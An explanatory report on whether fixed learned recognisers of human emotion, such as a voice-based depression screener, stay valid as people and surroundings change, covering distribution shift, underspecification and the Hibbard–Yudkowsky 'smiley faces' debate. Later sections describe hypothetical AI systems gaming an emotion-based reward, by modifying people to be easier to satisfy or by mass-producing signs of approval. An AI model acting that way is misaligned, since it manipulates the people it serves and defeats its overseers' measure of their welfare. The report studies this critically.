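# Whether learned models of human emotional states stay valid as environments change

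## What a learned model of emotional states is, and why its validity is in question

A learned model of emotional states, or *recogniser*, is a computer program that estimates how a person feels, or how well their life is going, from signals such as a face, a voice, a piece of writing or the readings of a wearable sensor. Its makers collect examples from many people and give each one a *label*, such as "happy", "distressed" or "moderately depressed". A learning algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs come close to those labels. The trained recogniser can then estimate people's states from unlabelled examples.

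The examples come from particular people at a particular time. A recogniser is *fixed* if its parameters and criteria do not change after training. The people around it keep changing, and some of that change may come from AI systems, which alter how people live, what they feel and how they show it. So a fixed recogniser might stop measuring what its makers built it to measure.

### One recogniser from start to finish

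Kintsugi Voice, a tool from a Californian company called Kintsugi, screens for depression by the sound of speech. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, describe how it works and how well. (Three of the five authors worked for the company.)

The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media between February 2021 and July 2022. Participants used their own phone or computer to record a spoken answer of at least 25 seconds to "How was your day?" They also filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how often they have had each of nine depression symptoms, from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more out of 27 counted as moderate to severe depression. The labels therefore came from the participants' own ratings, not from a clinician's diagnosis. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained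 after the researchers removed ineligible participants and unusable recordings.

The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of the recordings. According to the *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), they compressed the acoustic features of the speech and trained a four-layer neural network to predict the questionnaire result from them. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1. The tool returns "Signs of Depression Detected" if the number is above 0.5631 and "Signs of Depression Not Detected" if it is below 0.4449. In between, it recommends further evaluation.

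The tool returned no result for 920 of the other 4,456 recordings. Among the rest, it flagged 71.3% of the people who scored over the questionnaire's cut-off (its *sensitivity*) and left 73.5% of those below it unflagged (its *specificity*). The average of the two, the *balanced accuracy*, is about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sensitivity was lower for men (59.3%) than for women (74.0%). One possible reason given in the paper is that men made up only 27% of the training sample.

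The tool is presented as an aid to clinicians, not as a substitute for a clinical interview. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Kintsugi describes software that runs in the background of a telehealth call and prompts the clinician to explore further. The model card for the successor, Kintsugi's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists continuous monitoring among the intended uses. That model was trained on speech from about 35,000 people, who each talked for about a minute on topics such as a favourite hobby, according to Kintsugi's *dam-dataset*.

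The company has since closed its commercial operations and released its models to the public, as its founder Grace Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*. Anyone can now download the successor with its trained parameters. Users can adjust the thresholds to suit their own patients, but the scoring stays the same unless someone retrains the model, which is now up to whoever downloads it.

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a recogniser that uses words as well as sound, on 2,007 calls between members of a health plan and their case managers. The case managers had gone through the questionnaire with members during the calls, so the researchers first masked those passages to prevent the model from using the answers. On calls whose scores the developers had not seen, the model's estimates differed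 from the questionnaire total by an average of about four points out of 24.

Many models that recognise everyday emotion use labels from outside observers, who look at a photograph or read a post and name the emotion they perceive. These observers often disagree. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) cites an average agreement of around 60% between annotators of a widely used collection of faces.

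### State, expression, report and output

For a woman in the third week of a depressive episode, the *state* is the episode, with its low mood and lost sleep. Its *expression* is what other people could observe, perhaps slower speech with longer pauses. Her *report* is her score of 12 on the questionnaire. The recogniser's *output* is the value of 0.61 it computes from her voice.

Any of these can differ from the others. She may sound more cheerful at work than she feels. She may tick lower numbers than her symptoms warrant, which older adults tend to do, according to Kintsugi's model card. And the model may be wrong about her. Most important for the rest of this report, the recogniser never has access to the state itself. It receives expression as input, and its training labels are either reports or observers' judgements of the expression.

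In two 2025 studies, observers' emotion labels agreed poorly with people's own. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 123 social media users labelled 729 of their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", and strangers and language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the users, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, and annotators of the user's own age group, gender and race did better than others, but agreement was low for all of them. The users marked the emotions they believed each post *expressed*, so the study probably understates the gap between an observer's label and what the person felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar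 gap in customer service conversations, where agreement between participants' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators was about 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Accuracy and validity

*Accuracy* is agreement between a recogniser's output and a label. Kintsugi Voice's sensitivity and specificity measure its accuracy, with a questionnaire score as the label.

*Validity* is the degree to which an output measures the state it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a test's scores, not to the test itself, and that the psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to it. A test may omit part of what it should measure, or its scores may depend on something other than what it should measure. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) gives an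 example of the first threat, a depression screener that only detects patients who say "I am depressed". That screener would look accurate in a dataset where most depressed people say so. Mazur and colleagues describe a possible example of the second, warning that an algorithm may come to treat a masculine voice as a sign that depression is unlikely.

A speech experiment shows accuracy holding while validity appears to fail. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained a model on podcast recordings to estimate *activation*, the dimension of emotion that runs from calm to excited. The labels came from outside listeners. They then tested the model on a different collection, in which people spoke for about two minutes at a time and rated their own activation after each monologue. The measure of agreement was the concordance correlation coefficient,

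$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations and the $\mu$s their means. It equals 1 only if the two sets are identical, and it falls when they scatter or when one sits systematically above the other.

Against listeners' labels for the new recordings, the model scored 0.48. Against the speakers' own ratings it scored about 0.03.

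The two tests differ slightly, since listeners rated clips of about twelve seconds and speakers rated whole monologues. But averaging the model's scores over each monologue did not bring them closer to the speakers' ratings, and the listeners' ratings agreed with the speakers' no better than the model's did. The model had learned to predict how excited people sound to others, as it was trained to do, but in these recordings that carried almost no information about how excited the speakers said they were.

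The speakers may have misjudged themselves, and the data can't rule out that the listeners were closer to the truth, since a self-report is not the emotional state itself either. Still, anyone who wants to sell the score as a measure of what people feel needs evidence for that interpretation, and the speakers' own reports, the best evidence available, contradict it. The model also did not fail in every case. It kept a modest agreement of 0.26 with speakers' ratings of *valence*, the dimension from negative to positive. In a collection of acted conversations, its agreement on activation fell only from 0.61 to 0.53, but those speakers rated themselves later while watching their own recordings, which put them in much the same position as an outside observer.

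The depression model is judged against the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that is itself an imperfect measure of depression. Mazur and colleagues put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at 88% and name the clinical interview as the reference standard. If the voice model's output depends on a person's clinical condition only through their questionnaire result, the model would flag 0.88 × 71.3% + 0.12 × 26.5%, or about 66%, of people with depression, and by the same reasoning clear about 68% of people without it. These estimates could be too low, because a voice may carry traces of depression that the questionnaire misses, or too high, because the model may rely on something that merely accompanies high scores. Only comparing the model's output with clinical interviews can settle this, and Kintsugi's slides mention such a study.

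Developers often skip this kind of check. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) audits a standard dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, from which Li and colleagues took their list of emotions. The dataset's makers reported how well their annotators agreed. They did not explicitly test whether the labels were distinct from topic, style or length, and did not test the labels against any external criterion.

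All of this concerns a recogniser when it is first built. Its validity at that point depends on how people express emotional states and how they report them, and both can change while the recogniser's parameters stay the same.

### Monitor and reward

A model's validity depends partly on what people do with its output. Kintsugi Voice is a *monitor*, a model whose output goes to a person who decides what to do. If it flags a patient wrongly, the clinician can discover the error by asking a few questions.

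The other use is as a *reward*, a number that training pushes an AI system to raise. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small language model in this way to comfort people in distress. The people were simulated. A second language model played the user, with a persona, a situation and a hidden intention, and after every reply it updated a score from 0 to 100 for how that user felt. The reward for a conversation was the final score $e_T$ as a fraction of the maximum:

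$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

Training raised the model's average score on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2. The benchmark's scores come from the same kind of simulated user as the one used in training, so the result shows that the model became very good at raising the score. To support the further claim that real people would feel better, Wang and colleagues point to correlations between the simulator's scores and established psychological instruments.

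Recent papers continue to introduce variants. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores the simulated user's emotion on a simpler scale of +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) scores the simulated user's emotional and cognitive states separately and weights them by the user's current needs.

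A mistake does more harm here than in a monitoring system because no clinician reviews the score before it takes effect. Training also favours any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour that earns it only because the recogniser is wrong. Replacing the simulated user with a recogniser of real people would give something close to a proposal made a quarter of a century ago.

### Hibbard's proposal and his change of mind

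Bill Hibbard wanted an alternative to Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that laws are ambiguous, that a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes, and that giving machines the right values would be safer. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed doing this in two stages. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more intelligent machines as their basic values. This fixed recogniser would supply the superintelligence's reward, so human happiness would reinforce its behaviour and human unhappiness would discourage it.

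Three years later, Hibbard questioned whether the recogniser should be fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he wrote that supervised learning could produce static recognition of happiness, but that the world is changing, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence", and it would be safer for machines to keep relearning recognition from human agreement. The quoted phrase matters because the machines that depend on the recogniser would themselves be changing the people whose emotions it has to recognise. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) added that the need to relearn would grow as technology let people modify their bodies. It also specified the target as long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure, which presumably makes a momentary smile much weaker evidence.

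Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quoted the 2001 passage in a draft chapter and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In a June email to a public mailing list, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that the 2004 design had replaced the earlier one. Ten days later he repudiated his statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. He was not sure that hard-wiring must end badly, because people might be happier if they could take on other physical forms, and a superintelligence that understood this might rebuild itself to keep recognising them. But if so, he asked, why not design continued learning into the system from the start? Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that both were flawed because the machine could earn more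 reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy.

Hibbard argued from scenarios and offered no measurements. His change of mind depends on whether a fixed recogniser stays valid as people and their surroundings change and, if it does not, whether relearning keeps it valid. Evidence can help answer both questions.

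## How a change in people or surroundings makes a fixed classifier wrong

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a fixed recogniser learned from and the data it is used on, and it can make the recogniser less accurate. Researchers usually sort these shifts into three kinds. Developers can correct for some of them using only new recordings or messages, but for others they have to find out again how people feel.

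### Three kinds of shift

Let $y$ be a person's state, with 1 for distressed and 0 for not distressed. Let $x$ be their expression, the recogniser's input. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common each expression is, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that someone with that expression is distressed. $P(y)$ is the share of people in each state, and $P(x\mid y)$ describes how people in that state express themselves. Both factorizations always hold, and each kind of shift changes only some of these four terms.

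In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. Suppose a messaging app raises its length limit and people write longer messages. Any given message is still as likely to come from someone in distress as it was before. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the similar example of Twitter's move from 140 to 280 characters.

In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not. For example, a large employer closes and more people in the town become distressed, but they talk the way distressed people there always have.

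In *concept shift*, the link between state and expression changes, so both $P(x\mid y)$ and $P(y\mid x)$ change. The skull emoji is an example. *Semantic Journeys* (2021) used six years of tweets to trace which words appeared in the same contexts as each emoji. In 2012 the skull's nearest neighbours included "zombie" and "corpse". Versions of "lmao" joined them in 2013 and had replaced them by 2014. A recogniser trained on the 2012 tweets might mistake a later joke for something grim. Most emoji in the study kept their meaning, so a fixed model would not have gone wrong everywhere. Concept shift also happens when people start to hide what they feel.

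Definitions vary a little. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, define concept shift as any change in $P(y\mid x)$. But label shift changes $P(y\mid x)$ too, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

When distress becomes more common, a flat voice is more likely to belong to a distressed person, even if nobody speaks differently. So it is cleaner to also require $P(x\mid y)$ to change, as González and colleagues do. Holzinger and Colletti add that the shifts often occur together in practice.

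### A distress classifier

Suppose a university runs a *classifier*, a recogniser that sorts cases into classes, on the messages of 1,000 students to detect distress. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9. If the *prevalence* of distress is 20%, meaning that 200 of the students are distressed, the classifier flags 160 of them and 80 of the other 800. It therefore flags 240 students, or 24% of the total, and two thirds of those flagged are distressed.

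If prevalence then falls to 10%, with no change in how anyone writes, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 distressed students and 90 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 170 flagged students, or 47%, are distressed, so a counsellor who calls everyone on the list will find that most are not. This happens even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the share of students classified correctly rises slightly, from 88% to 89%.

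The flag rate is also a poor estimate of prevalence. It was 24% when the truth was 20%, and 17% when the truth was 10%. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the usual correction. Write $f$ for the flag rate, $p$ for prevalence, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity. Flags come from distressed people the classifier catches and from others it flags by mistake:

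$$f = s\,p+(1-c)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the estimate

$$\hat p=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

For the two student populations this returns 20% and 10%, as it should.

The correction can make a large difference. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV. Edwards and colleagues also state that the sensitivity and specificity must carry over to the new population, which is the most important condition here.

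### When hiding looks like recovery

Suppose prevalence is 20% again, but students hear that their tutors can read the results, and some begin to hide their distress, so sensitivity falls to 0.5. The classifier now flags 100 of the 200 distressed students and still flags 80 of the others, so the flag rate is 18%.

The university does not know that sensitivity has fallen. It puts the old values into the correction and gets

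$$\hat p=\frac{0.18+0.9-1}{0.8+0.9-1}=\frac{0.08}{0.7}\approx 11.4\%.$$

Distress seems to have nearly halved, although exactly as many students are distressed as before. If the true sensitivity is now $s'$ and specificity has not changed, the estimate is always

$$\hat p = p\,\frac{s'+c-1}{s+c-1},$$

which here is four sevenths of the true figure. A larger sample won't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to the wrong number.

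A real fall in distress would produce the same flag rate. If 114 of the 1,000 students (11.4%) were distressed and wrote as distressed students always had, the classifier would flag about 91 of those 114 and 89 of the other 886, which is again 180 flags, or 18%.

There is a third possibility. Perhaps the mix of messages has changed, but a flag means what it used to mean: two thirds of flagged students are distressed, and so are 5.3% of the unflagged. That is covariate shift in the classifier's output, and it implies a prevalence of 16.3%. All three explanations fit the same 180 flags per 1,000 students:

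| What happened | Distressed | Distressed and flagged | Distressed and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer students are distressed (label shift) | 114 | 91 | 23 |
| The mix of messages changed (covariate shift) | 163 | 120 | 43 |
| Students hide their distress (concept shift) | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Distress could also have risen to 30% while sensitivity fell to 0.37, and the flag rate would still be 18%. The flag rate alone can't show which change occurred, because it gives only one equation for three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity).

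One might hope that the messages themselves would give hiding away, since they hold far more information than a flag. Sometimes they would. If students overdo the cheerfulness, their messages may resemble neither the old distressed messages nor the old untroubled ones, and label shift could not explain them. But suppose that three in seven distressed students now write exactly as untroubled students do. The classifier flags these students at the false-alarm rate of 0.1, so overall sensitivity is $\frac{4}{7}\times 0.8+\frac{3}{7}\times 0.1=0.5$, as in the example. Let $D$ be the old distribution of distressed students' messages and $N$ that of everyone else's. The messages the university receives now follow the distribution

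$$0.2\left(\tfrac{4}{7}D+\tfrac{3}{7}N\right)+0.8\,N\approx 0.114\,D+0.886\,N.$$

A real fall to 11.4% would produce exactly the same distribution of every word count and every score, so no analysis of the unlabelled messages could tell the two cases apart.

Fresh labels can show whether distress has really fallen or students are hiding it. Someone has to interview a sample of students to find out who is distressed, and students who hide it from the classifier have to admit it to the interviewer. Unflagged students are the more informative group to interview. Among flagged students, about 51% are distressed if distress has really fallen and 56% if students are hiding it, a gap that a small sample could easily miss. Among unflagged students, the figures are under 3% and about 12%. A counsellor who follows up only flagged students misses this evidence, and a clinician who checks only a depression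 tool's positive results likewise learns nothing about the patients the tool has stopped detecting.

### What developers can correct without new labels

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy after a shift. Suppose developers know the old joint distribution exactly and how common every input is now. Unless they restrict the kind of classifier, they can work out its new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible new $P(y\mid x)$. Without such assumptions, the new $P(y\mid x)$ could be almost anything, so whether a correction works depends on whether its assumption about the shift is true.

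For label shift, the assumption is that $P(x\mid y)$ has not changed. Sensitivity and specificity then carry over, and the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the new prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same formula for a different kind of classifier, language models that grade other models' answers. They show that it remains unbiased if the share of correct answers changes, provided the judge's error rates do not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing only the share of true cases. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14. (When the shares matched, the paper's own method was more precise.)

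Once developers know the new prevalence $p'$, they can also correct the probability for each person, by multiplying the odds of distress:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}.$$

At 20% prevalence, the odds that a flagged student was correctly flagged were 2 to 1. At 10% prevalence, the odds fall to 0.89 to 1, which is the same 47% probability found by counting.

If developers assume covariate shift, meaning that $P(y\mid x)$ has not changed, they can reweight their old labelled data to match the new inputs. If long messages have become three times as common, each long message in the labelled data counts three times as much. As Garg and colleagues note, this also requires the old data to cover every kind of input that now occurs. If nobody wrote long messages before, the old data contain none to reweight.

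The two corrections are not interchangeable. González and colleagues tested six methods for estimating the share of positive product reviews, with 5,000 reviews for training and 500 in each test sample. One method, known as SLD, assumes label shift and repeatedly re-estimates the share and the individual probabilities until they agree. A simpler method averages the classifier's probabilities. When the researchers changed only the share of positive reviews, moving it by 50 percentage points, SLD was the most accurate of the six methods. It missed the true share by 2 to 3 points, while averaging missed by about 16. They then trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both. SLD was the least accurate method in this test, missing by 20 points compared with 6.5 for averaging.

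Developers usually don't know which kind of shift they face. González and colleagues write that there is no general way to identify it reliably. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) similarly concludes that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) allows both kinds of shift at once by studying shifts in which the probability of each pair $(x,y)$ changes by a factor for $x$ times a factor for $y$. Hiding distress does not fit this form, because it changes how distressed people express themselves but not how everyone else does. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the labels and only a few features shift. That might suit a recogniser with several inputs, if people mask their voices but their sleep data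 remain as informative as before. But developers would have to know that the remaining signals are still reliably linked to emotional states, and that link is what is in doubt.

In general, handling concept shift requires new labels. González and colleagues compare it to a virus that mutates and causes different symptoms, so a model based on the old symptoms miscounts cases. They knew of no method for estimating prevalence that was designed to handle concept shift.

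Moving the threshold does not solve the problem either. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) compared classifiers trained on three collections of texts, which differed in source and in how annotators had labelled them. On the same 2,765 texts, one classifier found fear in 71% and another in 8%, but the two ranked the texts by fear in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90). Across all the emotions compared, adjusting for how common each label had been in training halved the average gap between the classifiers' probabilities. For surprise, however, the rank correlation was only 0.33 in the worst case, and no adjustment that preserves a classifier's ranking can fix a disagreement about ranking. These classifiers differed because of their training data, not the passage of time, but hiding distress causes the same difficulty. It moves distressed students down the ranking,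 among students who are fine, so a lower threshold would flag both.

### Why an input alarm can stay silent

Since labels are slow and expensive to collect, many organisations monitor the inputs instead. Software compares recent data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, found that changes in inputs and predictions received plenty of attention, but only two sources monitored concept shift.

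An alarm of this kind cannot detect a change in $P(y\mid x)$ if $P(x)$ stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that the distribution of any statistic computed from $x$ alone depends only on $P(x)$, so a change in $P(y\mid x)$ alone does not affect it.

The students can illustrate this too. Let distress rise from 20% to 35%, while three in seven distressed students write as if nothing were wrong. The messages then follow

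$$0.35\left(\tfrac{4}{7}D+\tfrac{3}{7}N\right)+0.65\,N=0.2\,D+0.8\,N,$$

which is the original distribution. The classifier flags 24% of students, as it always has, and the corrected estimate of prevalence is still 20%. Meanwhile the number of distressed students it misses has gone from 40 to 175 per 1,000, and its accuracy has dropped from 88% to 76%. In real life the two changes would rarely cancel out so exactly. But they need not cancel exactly to leave a difference too small to trigger an alarm.

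The classifier's confidence scores do not solve this problem. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy. The share of new examples above that threshold is then the predicted accuracy on the new data. On a range of image and text benchmarks, this method predicted accuracy two to four times better than earlier ones. For the students, it would still predict 88%, because the confidence scores have not changed. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts.

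In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) altered a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions in controlled ways. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift every time but never detected concept shift when the inputs stayed the same. In fraud detection, labels eventually arrive when customers complain about charges they did not make, but a person who hides distress may never produce a label.

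*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) tested a classifier that predicted whether respondents to a survey on mental health in technology workplaces had sought treatment. The classifier relied heavily on whether respondents said their mental health interfered with their work. The researchers built a statistical simulation of the survey and gradually weakened the link between those two answers, as if employees still struggled but increasingly preferred to help themselves. The share of positive predictions that were right fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Tests on the inputs gave no reliable warning. One raised occasional alarms, but these came with slight as well as severe drift and did not track the decline in performance. The researchers invented the drift, so the experiment does not show how often such changes occur.

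Alarms can also mislead. Monitoring software might well have detected the fall in the flag rate from 24% to 18%, and the university would have had good reason to take it as good news. Other alarms are triggered by harmless changes, such as longer messages that the classifier handles just as well.

New labels would tell the university how many students are distressed, but they might still not produce a good classifier. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) notes that accuracy can fall over time either because a model is out of date or because the data have become harder to classify. To separate the two, it divides the old model's accuracy on new data by the accuracy of a model trained on that new data. A ratio well below 1 means that retraining would help. A ratio close to 1 means that the newer model does hardly better, as may happen with school portraits, where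 male and female faces became harder for a model to tell apart over the decades. Distressed students who write exactly like their untroubled classmates are an extreme case of the second problem, because a classifier that reads only messages cannot pick them out, however recently it was trained.

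## How a classifier treats cases unlike any it was trained on

A recogniser can also receive inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose developers train one on ordinary video to detect happiness, and a video-call app later begins editing its users' faces to lift the corners of their mouths. The rules "this person is smiling" and "this picture shows a smile" gave the same answers on all the training videos, so the labels fit both equally well. The rules give different answers on the edited faces, and the training data does not show which one the developers wanted.

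### Many rules fit the same labels

Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the set of rules that training could reasonably return as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every rule the model can represent, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average error of rule $f$ on data like the training data, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Any two rules in this set give nearly identical answers on such data, so developers can't choose between them by testing on more of it. On other data the rules may differ widely.

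*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures the problem by the share of examples on which an unwanted rule agrees with the right one. If the rules agree on every example, as the two smile rules do on the training videos, the data have a *complete spurious correlation*.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The networks had the same design and data, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. On new photographs from the same collection, their average score was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on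 the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

The researchers also used photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 50.9% of these, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase reflects more mistakes, since average accuracy was only 25.9% in the unusual settings. Networks of a larger type, first trained on a much bigger collection, did better, but disagreement between them still rose from 9.4% to 25.3%.

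None of these networks recognised emotions. But D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models for language, medical records and medical images. For example, they trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the ten differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

### The smiley-face dispute

The argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky over tiny smiley faces was about underspecification, though neither of them used the word. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of assuming a contradiction by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He wrote that developers could train even a simple neural network to tell the two apart.

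Yudkowsky replied by email, and again in his essay *Magical Categories* (2008), that telling two pictures apart is a different task from classifying them. Any computer can distinguish a smiling person from a molecular smiley face by comparing pixels. To put them in different classes, it needs a rule about which differences matter, and pictures do not come labeled with their class.

His example has two datasets. The first holds eleven labelled pictures, and the AI encounters the second, without labels, after it has become a superintelligence:

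| Pictures | Label | Rule A: a real smile | Rule B: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | + | + | + |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | − | − | − |
| A fourth smile | none | + | + |
| More frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | none | − | − |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | − | + |

Both rules fit every label. People prefer rule A because of what they want from the AI, and that preference is not in the data.

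The essay supports this by counting the possible classification rules. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $N=2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^N$ possible rules for sorting them into two classes. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so $k$ labels leave $2^{N-k}$. For any unlabeled image, exactly half of the remaining rules give a plus and half a minus, so the labels alone carry no information about new images. A classifier's success on new images comes from its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning algorithm to prefer some of the rules that fit the labels over others.

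Yudkowsky argued that more intelligence would not supply the missing information either. He retold a story in which the US Army trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network worked on the researchers' own photographs but failed on the Pentagon's, because the tanks in the original photographs had all appeared on cloudy days and the network had learned to detect clouds. Even a planet-sized network trained on those photographs would have made the same mistake. Someone who wanted a cloud detector could also have supplied the same photographs and labels and ended up with a tank detector.

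Yudkowsky admits that the tank story may not be true, but there is a documented case in medicine. Lee, Yao and Finn explain that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin tube doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the tube, and then it does worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Some new cases also raise questions that nobody had to answer when the labels were made. The essay mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because life support did not exist then.

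Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on how to classify things, and that they depend on this agreement to understand one another. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. He accepted that people disagree about some cases and that no AI could match everyone on those.

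### How well each side's argument holds up

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against his own 2001 design, which keeps the recogniser separate from the superintelligence it rewards. Only the superintelligence needs to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy. It could know that nobody counts a molecular smiley face as a happy person while the fixed recogniser kept rewarding it for making such faces.

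Developers could train a network to reject smiley faces, but they would first have to think of smiley faces and label some examples. This training would cover only the cases they had thought of.

His reply is stronger for the 2004 design, in which recognition keeps learning from human agreement, because new labels could correct the rule when a strange case came up. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could mass-produce the signs of agreement too. The reply supports relearning, but not the idea that a fixed recogniser would handle the strange case correctly by itself.

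Yudkowsky's count gives equal weight to every possible rule, though nearly all of them are patternless lists of images that no practical algorithm would learn. The count therefore shows that a classifier needs an inductive bias, but not that the bias will be a bad one. Only experiments can show which rules real algorithms tend to learn. Results from the 50 image networks suggest that this tendency is often too weak to determine how unfamiliar cases are classified, while the success of language models suggests that training can convey human categories far better than the essay implied.

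### What language models changed

One critic of the essay described the molecular smiley faces to a modern language model, and it classified them as people would. Critics also point to a passage in the essay that ridicules the idea of building a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Neural networks now play chess extremely well, although defenders reply that the best-known systems also relied on search and on playing against themselves.

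The essay's defenders say that understanding a concept differs from being motivated by it. A superintelligence would understand what people mean by happiness but might still have other goals. A correct answer about smiley faces is weak evidence of a model's goals, because a model trained to give answers people like would give the same answer whatever its goals were.

The critics respond, correctly, that this was not the essay's argument. *Magical Categories* calls the real problem "one of communication", the difficulty of conveying a category through examples. The difference between knowing and caring also matters less for Hibbard's plan than it first appears, because the plan uses the learned classifier itself as the reward. If the classifier has learned the right category, the machine's reward depends on the right thing.

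A language model is trained on far more than eleven pictures: its data includes trillions of words, in which people talk about smiles, happiness and pretence. That text contains much of what Yudkowsky said the labels lacked. The model will therefore probably treat many odd cases as a person would, which helps anyone who builds a monitor on top of it.

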